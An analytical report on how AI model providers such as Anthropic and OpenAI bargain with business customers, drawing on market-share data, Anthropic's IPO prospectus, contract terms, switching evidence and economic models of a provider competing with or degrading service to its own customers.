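These shares imply an index of about 2,800 in 2025 and 4,100 in 2026. The 2026 figure is about as concentrated as a market with two or three equal companies. Menlo's figures are estimates, drawn partly from a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies, and the firm profits if Anthropic does well. But the gap between Menlo's and Du's results is probably due more to what each measured. Du relied partly on OpenRouter, where start-ups and independent developers shop around. Counting tokens also gives a cheap model as much weight as an expensive one. In Menlo's data, open-weight models accounted for 19% of the tokens American companies used but only 4% of their spending.

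The order of the leaders also depends on the measure. In August, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported that OpenAI was recovering against Anthropic, based on payment data from Ramp, a corporate card company. In a survey of 162 companies the same month, 33% mainly used OpenAI's platform to build AI agents, 24% used Google's and 11% used Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

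An adopter should care most about concentration in its own kind of work. Demirer and colleagues calculated the concentration index for separate uses on OpenRouter in 2025 and found values between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, and close to 8,000 for translation. The index for the whole platform was much lower. Two companies took 70% of the $34 billion that businesses spent on coding tools in 2026, according to *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026). High concentration doesn't prove that a firm lacks alternatives. Most translators on OpenRouter may use the same model because it is cheap and good enough, and could switch if its price rose.

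### Using several providers

A firm that already uses two providers, which economists call multi-homing, has paid some of the cost of switching in advance. In the original example, if testing a second model on the same work cuts s from $4 million to $1 million, the price falls by $1.5 million a year. The firm can get the lower price without moving any work, as long as its provider believes it could.

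Survey evidence suggests that most firms use more than one AI model. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2025 survey of business leaders about the AI tools their organisations used. Of the 281 who answered this question, 80% used tools based on more than one underlying model and 38% used four or more. The share using more than one was 91% in technology companies and 69% in manufacturing. The survey went to the mailing list of a Harvard institute and only 0.5% of recipients took part, so it probably over-represents enthusiasts. Three of the four researchers had advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases, and the fourth later joined an advisory council at Anthropic.

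Demirer and colleagues, however, examined usage records up to June 2025 for companies that bought model access through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and found that slightly more than half used a single model in a given month. Most of the others gave more than 90% of their usage to one model, a pattern the researchers interpret as experimentation. The records cover only Azure, where customers mostly used OpenAI models at the time, so they can't show whether a company also paid Anthropic or Google directly.

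The survey and the records can both be right, because they count different things. Using two providers strengthens a firm's bargaining position only when both models can do the same job. A company whose marketing staff use ChatGPT and whose programmers use Claude has two providers, but neither team has tested the other's tool on its own work. If Anthropic raises its price, the marketing team's ChatGPT accounts won't help the programmers much.

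### How quickly customers leave

Older models on OpenRouter lose their customers within months when better ones appear, so switching cannot be very hard. Zhang and colleagues followed 62 model versions that were among the most capable when they came out. The median version lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of the end of its launch period and about 96% within a year. Newer models from other providers took about four-fifths of the lost share. Price cuts on older models played almost no part in the shift.

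Spending on the platform grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, so the median version still on sale after a year earned nearly as many dollars as before, despite losing share. Some customers who dropped a version also moved to another from the same maker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, but four weeks after its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in late February, it had only a quarter of that share left. Demirer and colleagues found that use of the old model fell by nearly as much as use of the new one rose.

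These results suggest that when one provider's model improves, other providers' models soon improve too. A leading version faced 48 to 74 releases of comparable or better models from other providers over its life. When a developer's own release put it ahead of its main rivals, the lead shrank by 40% to 50% within a year. In the example, a $2 million advantage would shrink to between $1 million and $1.2 million, and the price would fall from $2.5 million to about $2 million. For customers who can switch, the market is therefore closer to the case in which both models improve and the adopter keeps the gain, though a provider can keep part of the gain from each new lead while it lasts.

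OpenRouter's customers switch models unusually readily, and Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that the platform handles just under 1% of the market. Even there, the speed of switching depends on the work. A leading model's share of use halved in about 9 weeks in programming and 22 in legal work, and didn't fall in translation. Zhang and colleagues expect slower switching among large companies with negotiated contracts and thoroughly tested systems, but their data don't include such companies.

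A provider could charge more to customers who are slow to switch, but at a posted price they pay the same as programmers who would leave within weeks. A provider that negotiates privately can charge the slower customers a higher price if it can tell which ones they are.

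## What contracts and accounts show about bargaining

Providers keep negotiated prices private, but a company that sells shares to the public has to describe its customers, costs and risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, is therefore the fullest public account of dealings between a model provider and its customers. An amendment a week later, Anthropic's *S-1/A-1*, added results for July to September. The 2025 figures are audited, but Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that those for the first nine months of 2026 are not.

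### The largest customers

According to McEachran's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million apiece. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10%.

| | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $33.2 billion |
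| Largest customers | Two at 12% each | None above 10% |
| Share sold through cloud companies | 47% | 48% |

The five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in those nine months. Figures in Sacra's *Anthropic* put their share at 21% in the third quarter, which implies nearly 30% in the first half. The share fell because everyone else's spending grew faster, not because the big customers were leaving. The five spent about $8.3 billion in nine months, more than Anthropic's entire revenue for 2025.

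程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, repeats a guess by some investors that Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025 were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. If they are right, about a quarter of Anthropic's sales depended on two companies whose users can pick a rival's model inside the same product. Either company could have sent work to other models without losing its own customers. But programmers liked Claude, and a coding tool without it would have been harder to sell, so both sides had something to lose.

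A small customer has little bargaining power. In the year to September 2026, about 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic. They provided 74% of its revenue, an average of $2.2 million each, so losing one of average size would have cost Anthropic about one dollar in 16,000. Roughly 40 million smaller customers, who must mostly be individuals, paid an average of about $230. The 40-person firm that pays $9,600 a year for office seats is in this group, and its whole bill is less than a salaried negotiator would cost Anthropic.

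Some large customers also bring their provider other customers. Sacra reports that Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees and that PwC builds it into work for clients. Snowflake, a listed software company, has a multi-year $200 million partnership with Anthropic that includes joint selling. If these companies left, Anthropic would lose the business they bring in as well as their own payments, which should help them negotiate.

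### The right to leave

Anthropic's contracts let many customers cut their use or stop with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. At the end of September, customers had committed to spend another $13.8 billion, which is less than 11 weeks' revenue at the third-quarter rate.

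Anthropic has made much larger commitments to its own suppliers, about $895.4 billion in total, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It owes much of this money even if its customers go elsewhere. Customers could therefore do it great damage if they acted together, but they bargain separately.

So far, customers have mostly spent more. Anthropic puts its net revenue retention at about 900%. The measure usually compares existing customers' current spending with their spending a year earlier, so a customer who spent $1 million then would on average spend $9 million now. This average can hide departures, because retention would still be 900% if one of two such customers left and the other raised its spending to $18 million.

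Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, is less impressed. He describes a business in a race against churn (the loss of customers), which has to keep renewing its product to earn back its costs. More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, which fits his view, but the figure would look the same if every customer had stayed and moved to the newest model.

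Slower growth in the third quarter is better evidence that customers respond to rivals. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47%, after rising by 144% in the second quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, though he also mentions claims that usage dips in summer, and he expected growth to pick up again. If he is right about model quality, customers responded to a weaker product by sending new work to a competitor, without needing to renegotiate anything.

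### Amazon and Google in the middle

*Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙) relays Reuters's findings from a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. Sales through Amazon and Google made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Reuters calculates that Anthropic paid them about $351 million in 2025 on sales of $2.16 billion, or 16 cents per dollar.

Amazon and Google are also Anthropic's investors, computing suppliers and competitors. They can see its prices and commercial terms, and Anthropic warned investors that this might affect how the two companies allocate computing capacity and which products they promote. They also collect customer payments for Anthropic. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, 60% of which was due to come through the two companies.

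But Amazon and Google would also suffer if Anthropic did badly, so neither has much reason to push its terms so far that Anthropic fails. Google's cloud business has a commitment from Anthropic worth about $121.3 billion. Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

Buying through a cloud company may make it easier for an adopter to switch models. Suppose a hospital pays $1 million a year for Claude on Amazon's cloud and moves the work to another developer's model that Amazon also sells. Anthropic loses its whole share, about $840,000 a year, while Amazon keeps the customer. The hospital keeps its existing contract and billing but still has to test the new model.

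### Who paid for scarce computing

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion serving its customers. That is a gross margin of 85%, the figure in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The median margin that Zhang and colleagues used for models on OpenRouter was 73%.

Part of the gap comes from accounting. Anthropic counts everything a cloud customer pays for its models as its own revenue and records the cloud company's fee as a marketing and partner expense, so the fee doesn't reduce its gross margin. If the clouds took the same 16 cents in 2026, the margin after their fees would be about 77%. OpenAI has told investors and staff that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that its method follows the accounting rules because it sets the price and delivers the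 service.

Research uses much more computing than customers do. Anthropic spent a total of about $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half, which left 45 cents of each dollar of revenue for staff and everything else.

Anthropic ran short of capacity in the third quarter and bought $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. It didn't pass the extra cost on to customers through higher prices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that contractual discounts and lower prices on new model versions reduced revenue by about $600 million, or about 3%, compared with the second quarter. Anthropic's operating margin, excluding share-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15%. It also cancelled a planned price rise for its Claude Sonnet 5 model, according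 to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

That suggests the seller has limited power over price. But the $600 million combines price cuts for all customers with discounts that only some negotiated, so it doesn't show how much a small adopter gained.

Scarcity also weakens a customer's threat to leave. Suppose a customer pays $10 million a year, and serving it costs $1.5 million on long-term computing or $6 million on short-term computing. In normal times, the provider would lose $8.5 million a year if the customer left. During a shortage, if the departure let the provider give up short-term capacity, it would lose only $4 million a year and so have less reason to offer a discount.

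### Committed spending and discounts

Anthropic has been trying to replace customers who can leave at any time with committed ones. Kahn reports that it increasingly offers large companies lower token prices in return for multi-year contracts with a minimum spend and no right to cancel.

How good such a contract is for the customer depends on what it pays for more tokens after using everything it bought. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic takes a hard line on discounts at that point and that OpenAI has seen an opening to be more flexible. Suppose a customer commits to pay $4 million a year for tokens that would cost $5 million at list price, a discount of 20%. Depending on the contract, it would either pay list price for any additional tokens or keep the discount.

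| Tokens used in the year, at list price | Cost without a contract | Cost if the discount ends | Cost if the discount continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $3 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| $5 million | $5 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| $8 million | $8 million | $7 million | $6.4 million |

A customer that uses too little pays $1 million and gets nothing for it. One that uses a lot pays 25% more per token after it reaches the cap, and its average discount falls from 20% to 12.5%. The customers that reach the cap first are those whose use has grown fastest, and they would probably find it hardest to switch providers.

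Economists use the term hold-up for a supplier's demand for better terms after the buyer has made investments that are worth less with anyone else. Enforcing a cap that both sides agreed to in advance is a mild case at most, because the customer could have asked for a price beyond the cap before signing, when several providers were competing for the work. Once the customer reaches the cap, only one provider has the work, and the switching cost in the bargaining formula weakens the customer's position. A provider that refuses to negotiate still risks losing business to a more flexible rival, as long as the customer can move at least some of its new work.

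Customers seem wary of larger commitments. Palazzolo writes in *It’s Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren’t Biting* that she and her colleagues have heard many stories of big companies renegotiating their annual contracts with model developers. Software sellers traditionally use renewals to persuade customers to commit to more, but this time some customers have refused.

Anthropic's customers increased their purchases faster than their commitments to future spending. Between June and September, the company's quarterly revenue rose by 47%, while the spending its customers had committed to rose by 28%, from $10.8 billion to $13.8 billion.

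One good reason to refuse a multi-year commitment is that prices fall so fast. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the price of a given quality of model falls 71% a year. At that rate, a firm that commits to $4 million a year for two years would need 3.4 times as much work of the same quality in the second year to spend the full amount. The average price paid fell by only 17%, so a firm that keeps moving to better models would need only 20% more tokens. Michael Levine, chief financial officer of the software company Fireblocks, told Axios that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space" because another provider might suddenly overtake the one he had signed with.

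These reports depend on who talks to journalists. A customer that is negotiating has a reason to let the seller know it might walk away, and a customer that quietly signed a larger contract is less newsworthy. The stories show that some large companies refused, but not how many did or what terms they got.

### Token bills and usage limits

Customers who pay per token carry the risk of heavy use, and in 2026 some of them complained loudly about it. A consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in a single month. The story is third-hand, and the sum would have been about 13% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter. Only about 250 customers spent more than $10 million in the year to September. The story could still be true, because $500 million is less than 2% of nine months' revenue and wouldn't have shown up in the prospectus.

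Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called companies' concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". He spoke hours after Anthropic filed its first listing papers and had an interest in making its investors nervous, but OpenAI had the same problem. In the Bain survey, 40% of companies said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Customers kept spending anyway, and Anthropic's revenue was 47% higher in the quarter after the complaints appeared.

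Under Anthropic's standard terms for larger organisations, the customer bears this risk. A company that signs up without a salesperson pays $20 a month for each seat, with a minimum of 20 seats, plus the same token prices as a developer for what its staff use. The seats cost at least $4,800 a year, and the usage charges have no built-in limit.

Subscribers with a usage allowance face a different risk, since the provider can shrink the allowance. Verdantix's *Enterprise Software Vendors Should Heed Warning From Anthropic’s Usage Limit Reduction* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the weekly limits of Claude Code, its coding agent, by 17%. For anyone who used the whole allowance, this works like a 20% price increase. A team of ten such programmers on $100 monthly subscriptions would need about two more, or $200 a month, to do as much as before. A team that used half its allowance would be unaffected.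 Like the change in how newer Claude models count tokens, the cut did not change the advertised price. Anthropic was paying extra for short-term computing that quarter, which is a plausible reason for the cut.

Verdantix treats the smaller allowance as a warning to software companies that build on other companies' models. Their providers could change token prices, usage limits or service terms, and could end a contract at short notice. Verdantix concedes that providers have not used many of these powers, because competition has generally pushed prices down. The warning is partly an analogy, because those software companies mostly buy tokens and the limits in question applied to subscribers.

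### Application companies between provider and customer

An application company that charges a flat monthly fee but pays its provider per token takes on the risk of higher token use in place of its customers. Suppose a coding assistant has 100 customers who each pay $20 a month. Eighty of them use $5 of tokens each and the other twenty use $80 each, so the company's token costs equal its revenue of $2,000 a month. If its provider then releases a model that needs 30% more tokens for the same work, and the company adopts it at the same price per token, the company would lose $600 a month on the same amount of work.

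| Response | Monthly revenue | Token costs | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Do nothing | $2,000 | $2,600 | −$600 |
| Raise everyone's fee to $30 | $3,000 | $2,600 | $400 |
| Limit each customer to $40 of tokens | $2,000 | $1,320 | $680 |
| Charge customers at cost for tokens beyond $40 | $3,280 | $2,600 | $680 |

If the company does nothing, its investors pay for the change. A higher fee makes light users pay for heavy ones, and some light users will leave. The last two responses earn the same gross profit, and heavy users either get less or pay more. Gross profit would be higher, at $1,080, if all twenty heavy users left, but they are the people most likely to recommend a coding tool to their colleagues.

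鲍 reports in *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路* that Cursor's gross margin stayed negative while its annualised revenue passed $1 billion, and that it struggled to raise money. Its investors were in effect paying part of its customers' bills. In January 2026 its chief executive, Michael Truell, called an emergency meeting and told staff that Cursor had to develop its own model. Its margin recovered after it built its own models and cut costs, according to 钛媒体's *Cursor做到600亿美元，还是没逃出模型厂的手掌心*. Cursor is private, so these accounts come from journalists, not audited figures.

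Cursor's size as a customer gave it less protection than one might expect. An employee who knew the figures said that Cursor had once provided 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. That could have been true only briefly, because Anthropic's 2024 revenue was about $380 million, half of which is $190 million, and Cursor's own annualised revenue was only about $100 million at the start of 2025. By 2025 no customer accounted for more than 12% of Anthropic's revenue. Staff at Cursor told reporters that both companies knew they needed each other, but Anthropic still launched a rival coding product.

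Cursor's founders may still do very well. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to a deal that let it either buy the company for $60 billion or pay $10 billion and supply computing of equal value. A buyer can pay that much for customers, staff and usage data even when the product has lost money on every sale, so a poor margin is an imperfect guide to how much an application company's owners will keep.

Revenue growth alone is an even poorer guide. The Information's *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* reports that revenue was surging at Cognition, which makes the coding assistant Devin, and at several other application companies despite competition from Anthropic and OpenAI. Cognition was also spending cash quickly. Token bills may be part of the reason, but growing start-ups also spend heavily on salaries and finding customers.

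Some software companies can protect their margins by having customers pay the model provider directly. Verdantix calls this "bring your own commercials," where the customer runs the software on tokens from its own contract with the provider. Suppose a seat costs $50 a month, including $20 of tokens. The software company could instead charge $30 and have the customer buy the tokens. If the same work then needs 30% more tokens, the customer pays $6 more and the software company still receives $30. A large customer with a 20% discount from its provider would pay $16 for the original tokens, while a small customer without a discount would pay $20.

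## When a provider competes with its customers

The claim's fourth premise is that a model provider can enter its customers' business. Anthropic has already done so in coding, where its Claude Code competes with Cursor, an Anthropic customer. The risk to an application company depends on how badly providers need income from applications, and on whether a provider gains by giving the customers it competes with worse service than its other customers.

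### Why selling tokens may not be enough

Narayanan and Kapur expect price competition to leave little lasting profit in selling tokens. They compared the business with six industries that needed enormous investment: railways, electricity, telecoms, aviation, cloud computing and chip-making. The companies that built the infrastructure seldom kept much of the value it created. Airlines, for example, typically earn net margins of 2% to 4%. Cloud computing and chip-making were partial exceptions. Cloud companies made it expensive for customers to leave, partly by charging them to move their data out, and TSMC became almost the only maker of the most advanced chips.

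They conclude that a model provider can escape thin margins only by coming close to a monopoly or by selling products built on its models. Since they think several companies will stay at the frontier, they expect providers to choose products.

In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) calculated how much revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need to justify what investors paid for their shares. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. In his stricter case, he assumes that investors want a return of 15% a year, that each company eventually turns 25% of its revenue into cash after all costs and investment, and that growth slows to 2% a year after the tenth year.

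On those assumptions, OpenAI's annual revenue has to grow from $24 billion to $1.32 trillion in ten years, and its cash flow in the tenth year would be $330 billion. If cash flow then grew by 2% a year, everything after the tenth year would be worth about $2.6 trillion at that point and $640 billion today, which is three-quarters of the valuation.

| Revenue needed in the tenth year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
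|---|---|---|---|
| 15% return, 25% cash margin | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion | $2.79 trillion |
| 10% return, 40% cash margin | $347 billion | $386 billion | $733 billion |
| 15% return, 25% cash margin, higher valuations | $2.25 trillion | $3.12 trillion | $5.37 trillion |
| 10% return, 40% cash margin, higher valuations | $593 billion | $820 billion | $1.41 trillion |

The higher valuations are $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, which Peterson took from press reports of funding talks and investors' expectations. If the world spent $5 trillion a year on AI software and services by 2036 (an assumption, not a forecast), the two companies would need 56% of it in the first case, 15% in the second and 107% in the third.

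Peterson concludes that selling access could be enough, but only under demanding conditions. The easier cases assume a 40% cash margin, whereas ServiceNow, an established software company, made 34.5% in 2025 by a roughly comparable measure. A 40% margin is hard to reconcile with the price competition that Narayanan and Kapur expect.

### Fees, stakes and royalties

OpenAI and Anthropic are also seeking income beyond subscriptions and tokens. Peterson searched company announcements and press reports for it.

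| Activity | Seller | What the provider gets |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | OpenAI | Advertisers' payments, worth more than $100 million a year within six weeks of a trial |
| Fitting AI into large companies' work | OpenAI Deployment Company | OpenAI has majority ownership, but outside investors reportedly have a guaranteed minimum return |
| Similar work for mid-sized companies | A new company that Anthropic set up with investment firms | Anthropic reportedly has a minority stake |
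| Accounting and IT services | Businesses owned by Thrive Holdings | OpenAI has a stake in Thrive Holdings of undisclosed size |
| Laboratory materials that GPT-5 helped develop | Ginkgo Bioworks | OpenAI has disclosed no royalty or stake |

In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, proposed licences and results-based payment for scientific discoveries made with AI. Anthropic has bought a biotechnology start-up, Coefficient Bio, but has announced no drug of its own. Peterson's inventory lists royalties to either company as still only a possibility.

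Services would have to become far more profitable to fill the gap. The consultancy Accenture generated $10.9 billion of cash in its 2025 financial year, about 3% of what OpenAI or Anthropic would need annually in the stricter case. A plan that disappoints investors can still hurt customers. An accountancy firm that pays to use OpenAI's models may now be competing with a business in which OpenAI holds a stake.

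Some customers can keep providers out of their business by developing their own AI. Figure, a robot maker, stopped working with OpenAI in 2025 because it needed models it could keep adapting to its machines. Ginkgo, by contrast, could use GPT-5 without adapting it because the model only had to propose experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory to run.

### How applications hold on to customers

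Narayanan and Kapur describe five ways a provider that sells applications can keep its customers or charge them more: stored context, ecosystems, contracts, habits and pricing by result.

Stored context, such as a firm's documents and past conversations, would make it hardest for customers to leave if it were held by an agent sold as a digital worker. Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, may be the first such agent from a major provider. An agent that works with every team learns things nobody has written down, and a firm that stops using it loses that knowledge unless the knowledge can be moved. Providers face an obstacle, because many business records sit in older systems such as Salesforce and SAP.

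A product keeps customers when other developers build add-ons for it, as they did for Windows. Model providers have had little success with this so far. OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT was unsuccessful, and Claude has too few plugins to make leaving difficult.

Contracts can commit a customer to spending for several years. A company with an established product can also bundle, as Microsoft does with Copilot and Google with Gemini. Suppose a buyer's office suite includes an assistant, and a separate assistant costs $20 a seat. Even if the separate one is worth $10 more to the buyer, the buyer will refuse it because it costs $20 extra. OpenAI and Anthropic have no office suite, so bundling works against them.

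Habits matter because people who rely on one product may lose the skill to work without it, and what they learn about it may not carry over to another. Some also grow attached to a product, and OpenAI brought back its GPT-4o model after users protested its removal. When buyers can't judge the quality of work even after receiving it, as with much professional advice, they tend to stay with a name they trust.

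Pricing by result lets a provider profit from customers who can't easily leave. Suppose a model settles a query from a firm's customer using 10 cents' worth of tokens and saves the firm $6. A provider that charges $2 for each settled query takes in 20 times what it would by charging for tokens, as long as no rival offers the same for $1. Results are also hard to measure. The firm could pack several problems into one query, and the provider could close queries without solving them.

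Much of this is still an ambition. Narayanan and Kapur point out that OpenAI and Anthropic have to win business from larger companies with established customers, some of which also rent computing power to them. Of the five, stored context should worry adopters most, because it builds up through ordinary use without anyone deciding to accept it.

### When worse service for rivals pays

An application company that builds on a competitor's model also risks what economists call vertical foreclosure, in which a supplier uses its control over an input to weaken the buyers it competes with. The supplier can do this by making the input slower or less reliable, without raising its price or cutting off access.

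Suppose a provider earns $6 a month from model access for each customer of a rival coding assistant, and $25 a month for each customer of its own assistant. It slows the model down for the rival, and 1,000 of the rival's customers leave. The provider loses $6,000 a month in access revenue. If 400 of those customers switch to its own assistant, it gains $10,000 a month and comes out $4,000 ahead. If only 200 switch, it gains $5,000 and is $1,000 worse off.

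Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, turns this trade-off into a formal model. One provider sells access to several identical rivals and runs its own application. It sets the quality of service for itself and for them, where quality covers speed, reliability, usage limits and access to features. Customers then choose among the applications by price, quality and personal taste. The provider gives rivals worse service than itself if

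αm·s_U(1 − s_U + s) > pρη/q

The left side is what the provider gains by widening the gap in service. Here α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the AI model, and m is the provider's margin on each customer of its own application. The provider's application has market share s_U, and each rival has share s. The right side is the access revenue the provider puts at risk. Each rival buys access with probability ρ, paying a fee p for service of quality q. How strongly rivals respond to service is measured by η. If η is 0.5, a 1% improvement in service makes a rival 0.5% more likely to buy access.

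For example, suppose α is 0.75, s_U is 40%, s is 20% and m is 1.67, in the model's own units. The left side is then 0.4. If p is 0.24, ρ and η are both 0.5, and the cost coefficient for service quality is 1, the provider does best by giving rivals service of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and itself 0.3. The right side is then 0.3. If η doubles to 1 and market shares stay the same, the provider raises its rivals' service to 0.3, the same as its own, and both sides equal 0.4.

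The gap widens when the provider earns a larger margin on its own application or when the AI model plays a larger role in the finished product. A higher access fee narrows it, because the provider loses more revenue with each rival that leaves. Falling token prices therefore have a drawback for application companies, because a provider that earns less from selling access loses less if poor access drives them away.

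In Besanson's model, each rival pays a flat fee, so the provider loses access revenue only when a rival doesn't buy at all. Under per-token pricing, the provider also loses revenue whenever a customer leaves a rival, as in the coding example. The model therefore overstates the temptation for providers that charge by use.

Switching costs make it more profitable for a provider to worsen its service to rivals once they depend on it. In a two-period version, the provider treats rivals well until they have built their products around its model, then worsens their service until they only barely prefer to stay. Suppose a rival earns $10 million a year with good service and could earn $9 million a year with another provider, after spending $3 million to move. If only the coming year counts, moving would leave the rival with $6 million, so the provider can worsen the service until the rival's profit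 falls to that level. Developers who expect this may never build the product.

A provider can also favour its own products when its assistant chooses tools for the user, for example by sending every chart request to its own design tool. Besanson finds that this bias grows when users are inattentive and when outsiders can't easily check the assistant's choices.

He also estimates the gap in service for each big provider, but those numbers are best ignored. His estimate for Google is 0.27, but with the inputs he lists for Google (0.8 for α, 0.4 for the margin and 1 for the cost coefficient), his formula gives less than 0.16 even if the provider has no access revenue to lose. He describes the estimates as illustrations, and they don't measure how any company treats its customers.

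### What a second provider changes

Besanson's model has only one provider, and he leaves a version with several to future work. He includes any switch to another provider in η, so the model allows for competition but doesn't explain it.

The coding example shows how much a second provider matters. The provider earned an extra $4,000 a month by giving its rival worse service, because 400 of the rival's customers moved to the provider's own assistant. But the rival still has 9,000 customers, who bring the provider $54,000 a month. If there is more than about a 7% chance that the rival will switch providers in response, giving it worse service loses the provider money on average. The threat to switch is believable if the rival has already tested a second model.

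Being able to switch providers protects a company less if every provider runs a competing application, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all do in coding. A coding company that leaves one of them may end up buying from another competitor. Each provider would still like to win its business, unless all three would rather see it fail. Open-weight models help because their makers can't cut off anyone who has downloaded them.

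### Coding tools and Windsurf

Coding is the clearest case of a provider competing with its own customers. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, and a year later Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares that together made up over 70% of the market. Cursor kept a large share while buying from a competitor, but its margins suffered. As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than other tools that used its models.

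Evidence that a provider had sabotaged a competing customer's service would be hard to find, because a shortage of computing can also slow service for everyone. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. 虎嗅网's *AI大厂进入相互设防阶段* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Google limited Meta's use of Gemini because it couldn't supply as much as Meta wanted to buy.

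Windsurf, a start-up with a coding application built on Claude, is the best-known case of a provider restricting access. In 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off the start-up's access to Claude models. Anthropic's chief science officer said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Brookings adds that Anthropic was also starting to sell Claude Code to the customers Windsurf was after. Either motive, or both, could explain the decision.

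Later cut-offs tend to support the explanation Anthropic gave. In August 2025 it ended OpenAI's access, saying that OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its release. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which was using Claude through Cursor, but Cursor kept its access. All three companies that were cut off either trained rival models or were about to be bought by a company that did.

Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from using its services to build "a competing product or service", which could cover a coding assistant or a legal tool. Brookings says all the major providers have policies that let them disconnect competing applications, but the Google and OpenAI terms it quotes forbid only the development of competing models. An application company should check which restriction its own contract contains.

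A provider that competes with its customers also gives the largest of them a reason to buy less or leave. In May 2026, Microsoft began cancelling most of its staff's Claude Code licences and steering staff to its own coding tool, according to a report by The Verge relayed by 虎嗅网.

### Lawyers and designers

In February 2026 Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, and shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which owns LexisNexis, fell. The fall reflected shareholders' fears rather than lost sales at either company. Brookings thinks investors probably overreacted, since most law firms won't build their own critical software and will still want an outside company to check it. Thomson Reuters and RELX both own legal archives that newcomers can't easily reproduce, but investors evidently didn't think this proprietary data would fully protect them.

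Software companies are preparing for more competition of this kind. 龙, in *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, relays an August 2026 report by The Information that the design company Canva now faces a competing product from Anthropic, and that the legal AI company Harvey, like Cursor, is training its own models. Some investors have warned developers that Anthropic may keep its most advanced technology for its own applications. That would be costly while selling access brings in billions of dollars, but Narayanan and Kapur cite the researcher Nathan Lambert's prediction that the leading laboratories will let sales of access decline to protect products with higher margins.

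### Reserving the best model

A provider can sell everyone the same model and keep a better one for itself and chosen partners. Besanson treats this separately from slow or unreliable service. He defines the tier gap, τ, as the difference in capability between the reserved and public models, divided by the reserved model's capability. The share of paying customers excluded from the reserved model is κ. The provider's gain grows with τ as long as some customers are excluded, and with κ as long as the reserved model is better.

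He argues that this advantage lasts as long as the provider withholds the model, whereas competitors can soon match better speed or reliability. His argument assumes a single provider. If another company releases an equally good model to everyone, the advantage disappears even if the provider withholds its own.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a test of how much restricted access is worth. In April 2026 the company gave a small group of large American organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The partners could use it to secure their own software and open-source code. On one test by a US government body, it scored 57.2, while Anthropic's best public model at the time scored 38.1, about a third lower.

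*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses public records of 177,104 software flaws from January 2024 to October 2026 to compare the partners with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese companies, the partners more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per company each month. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

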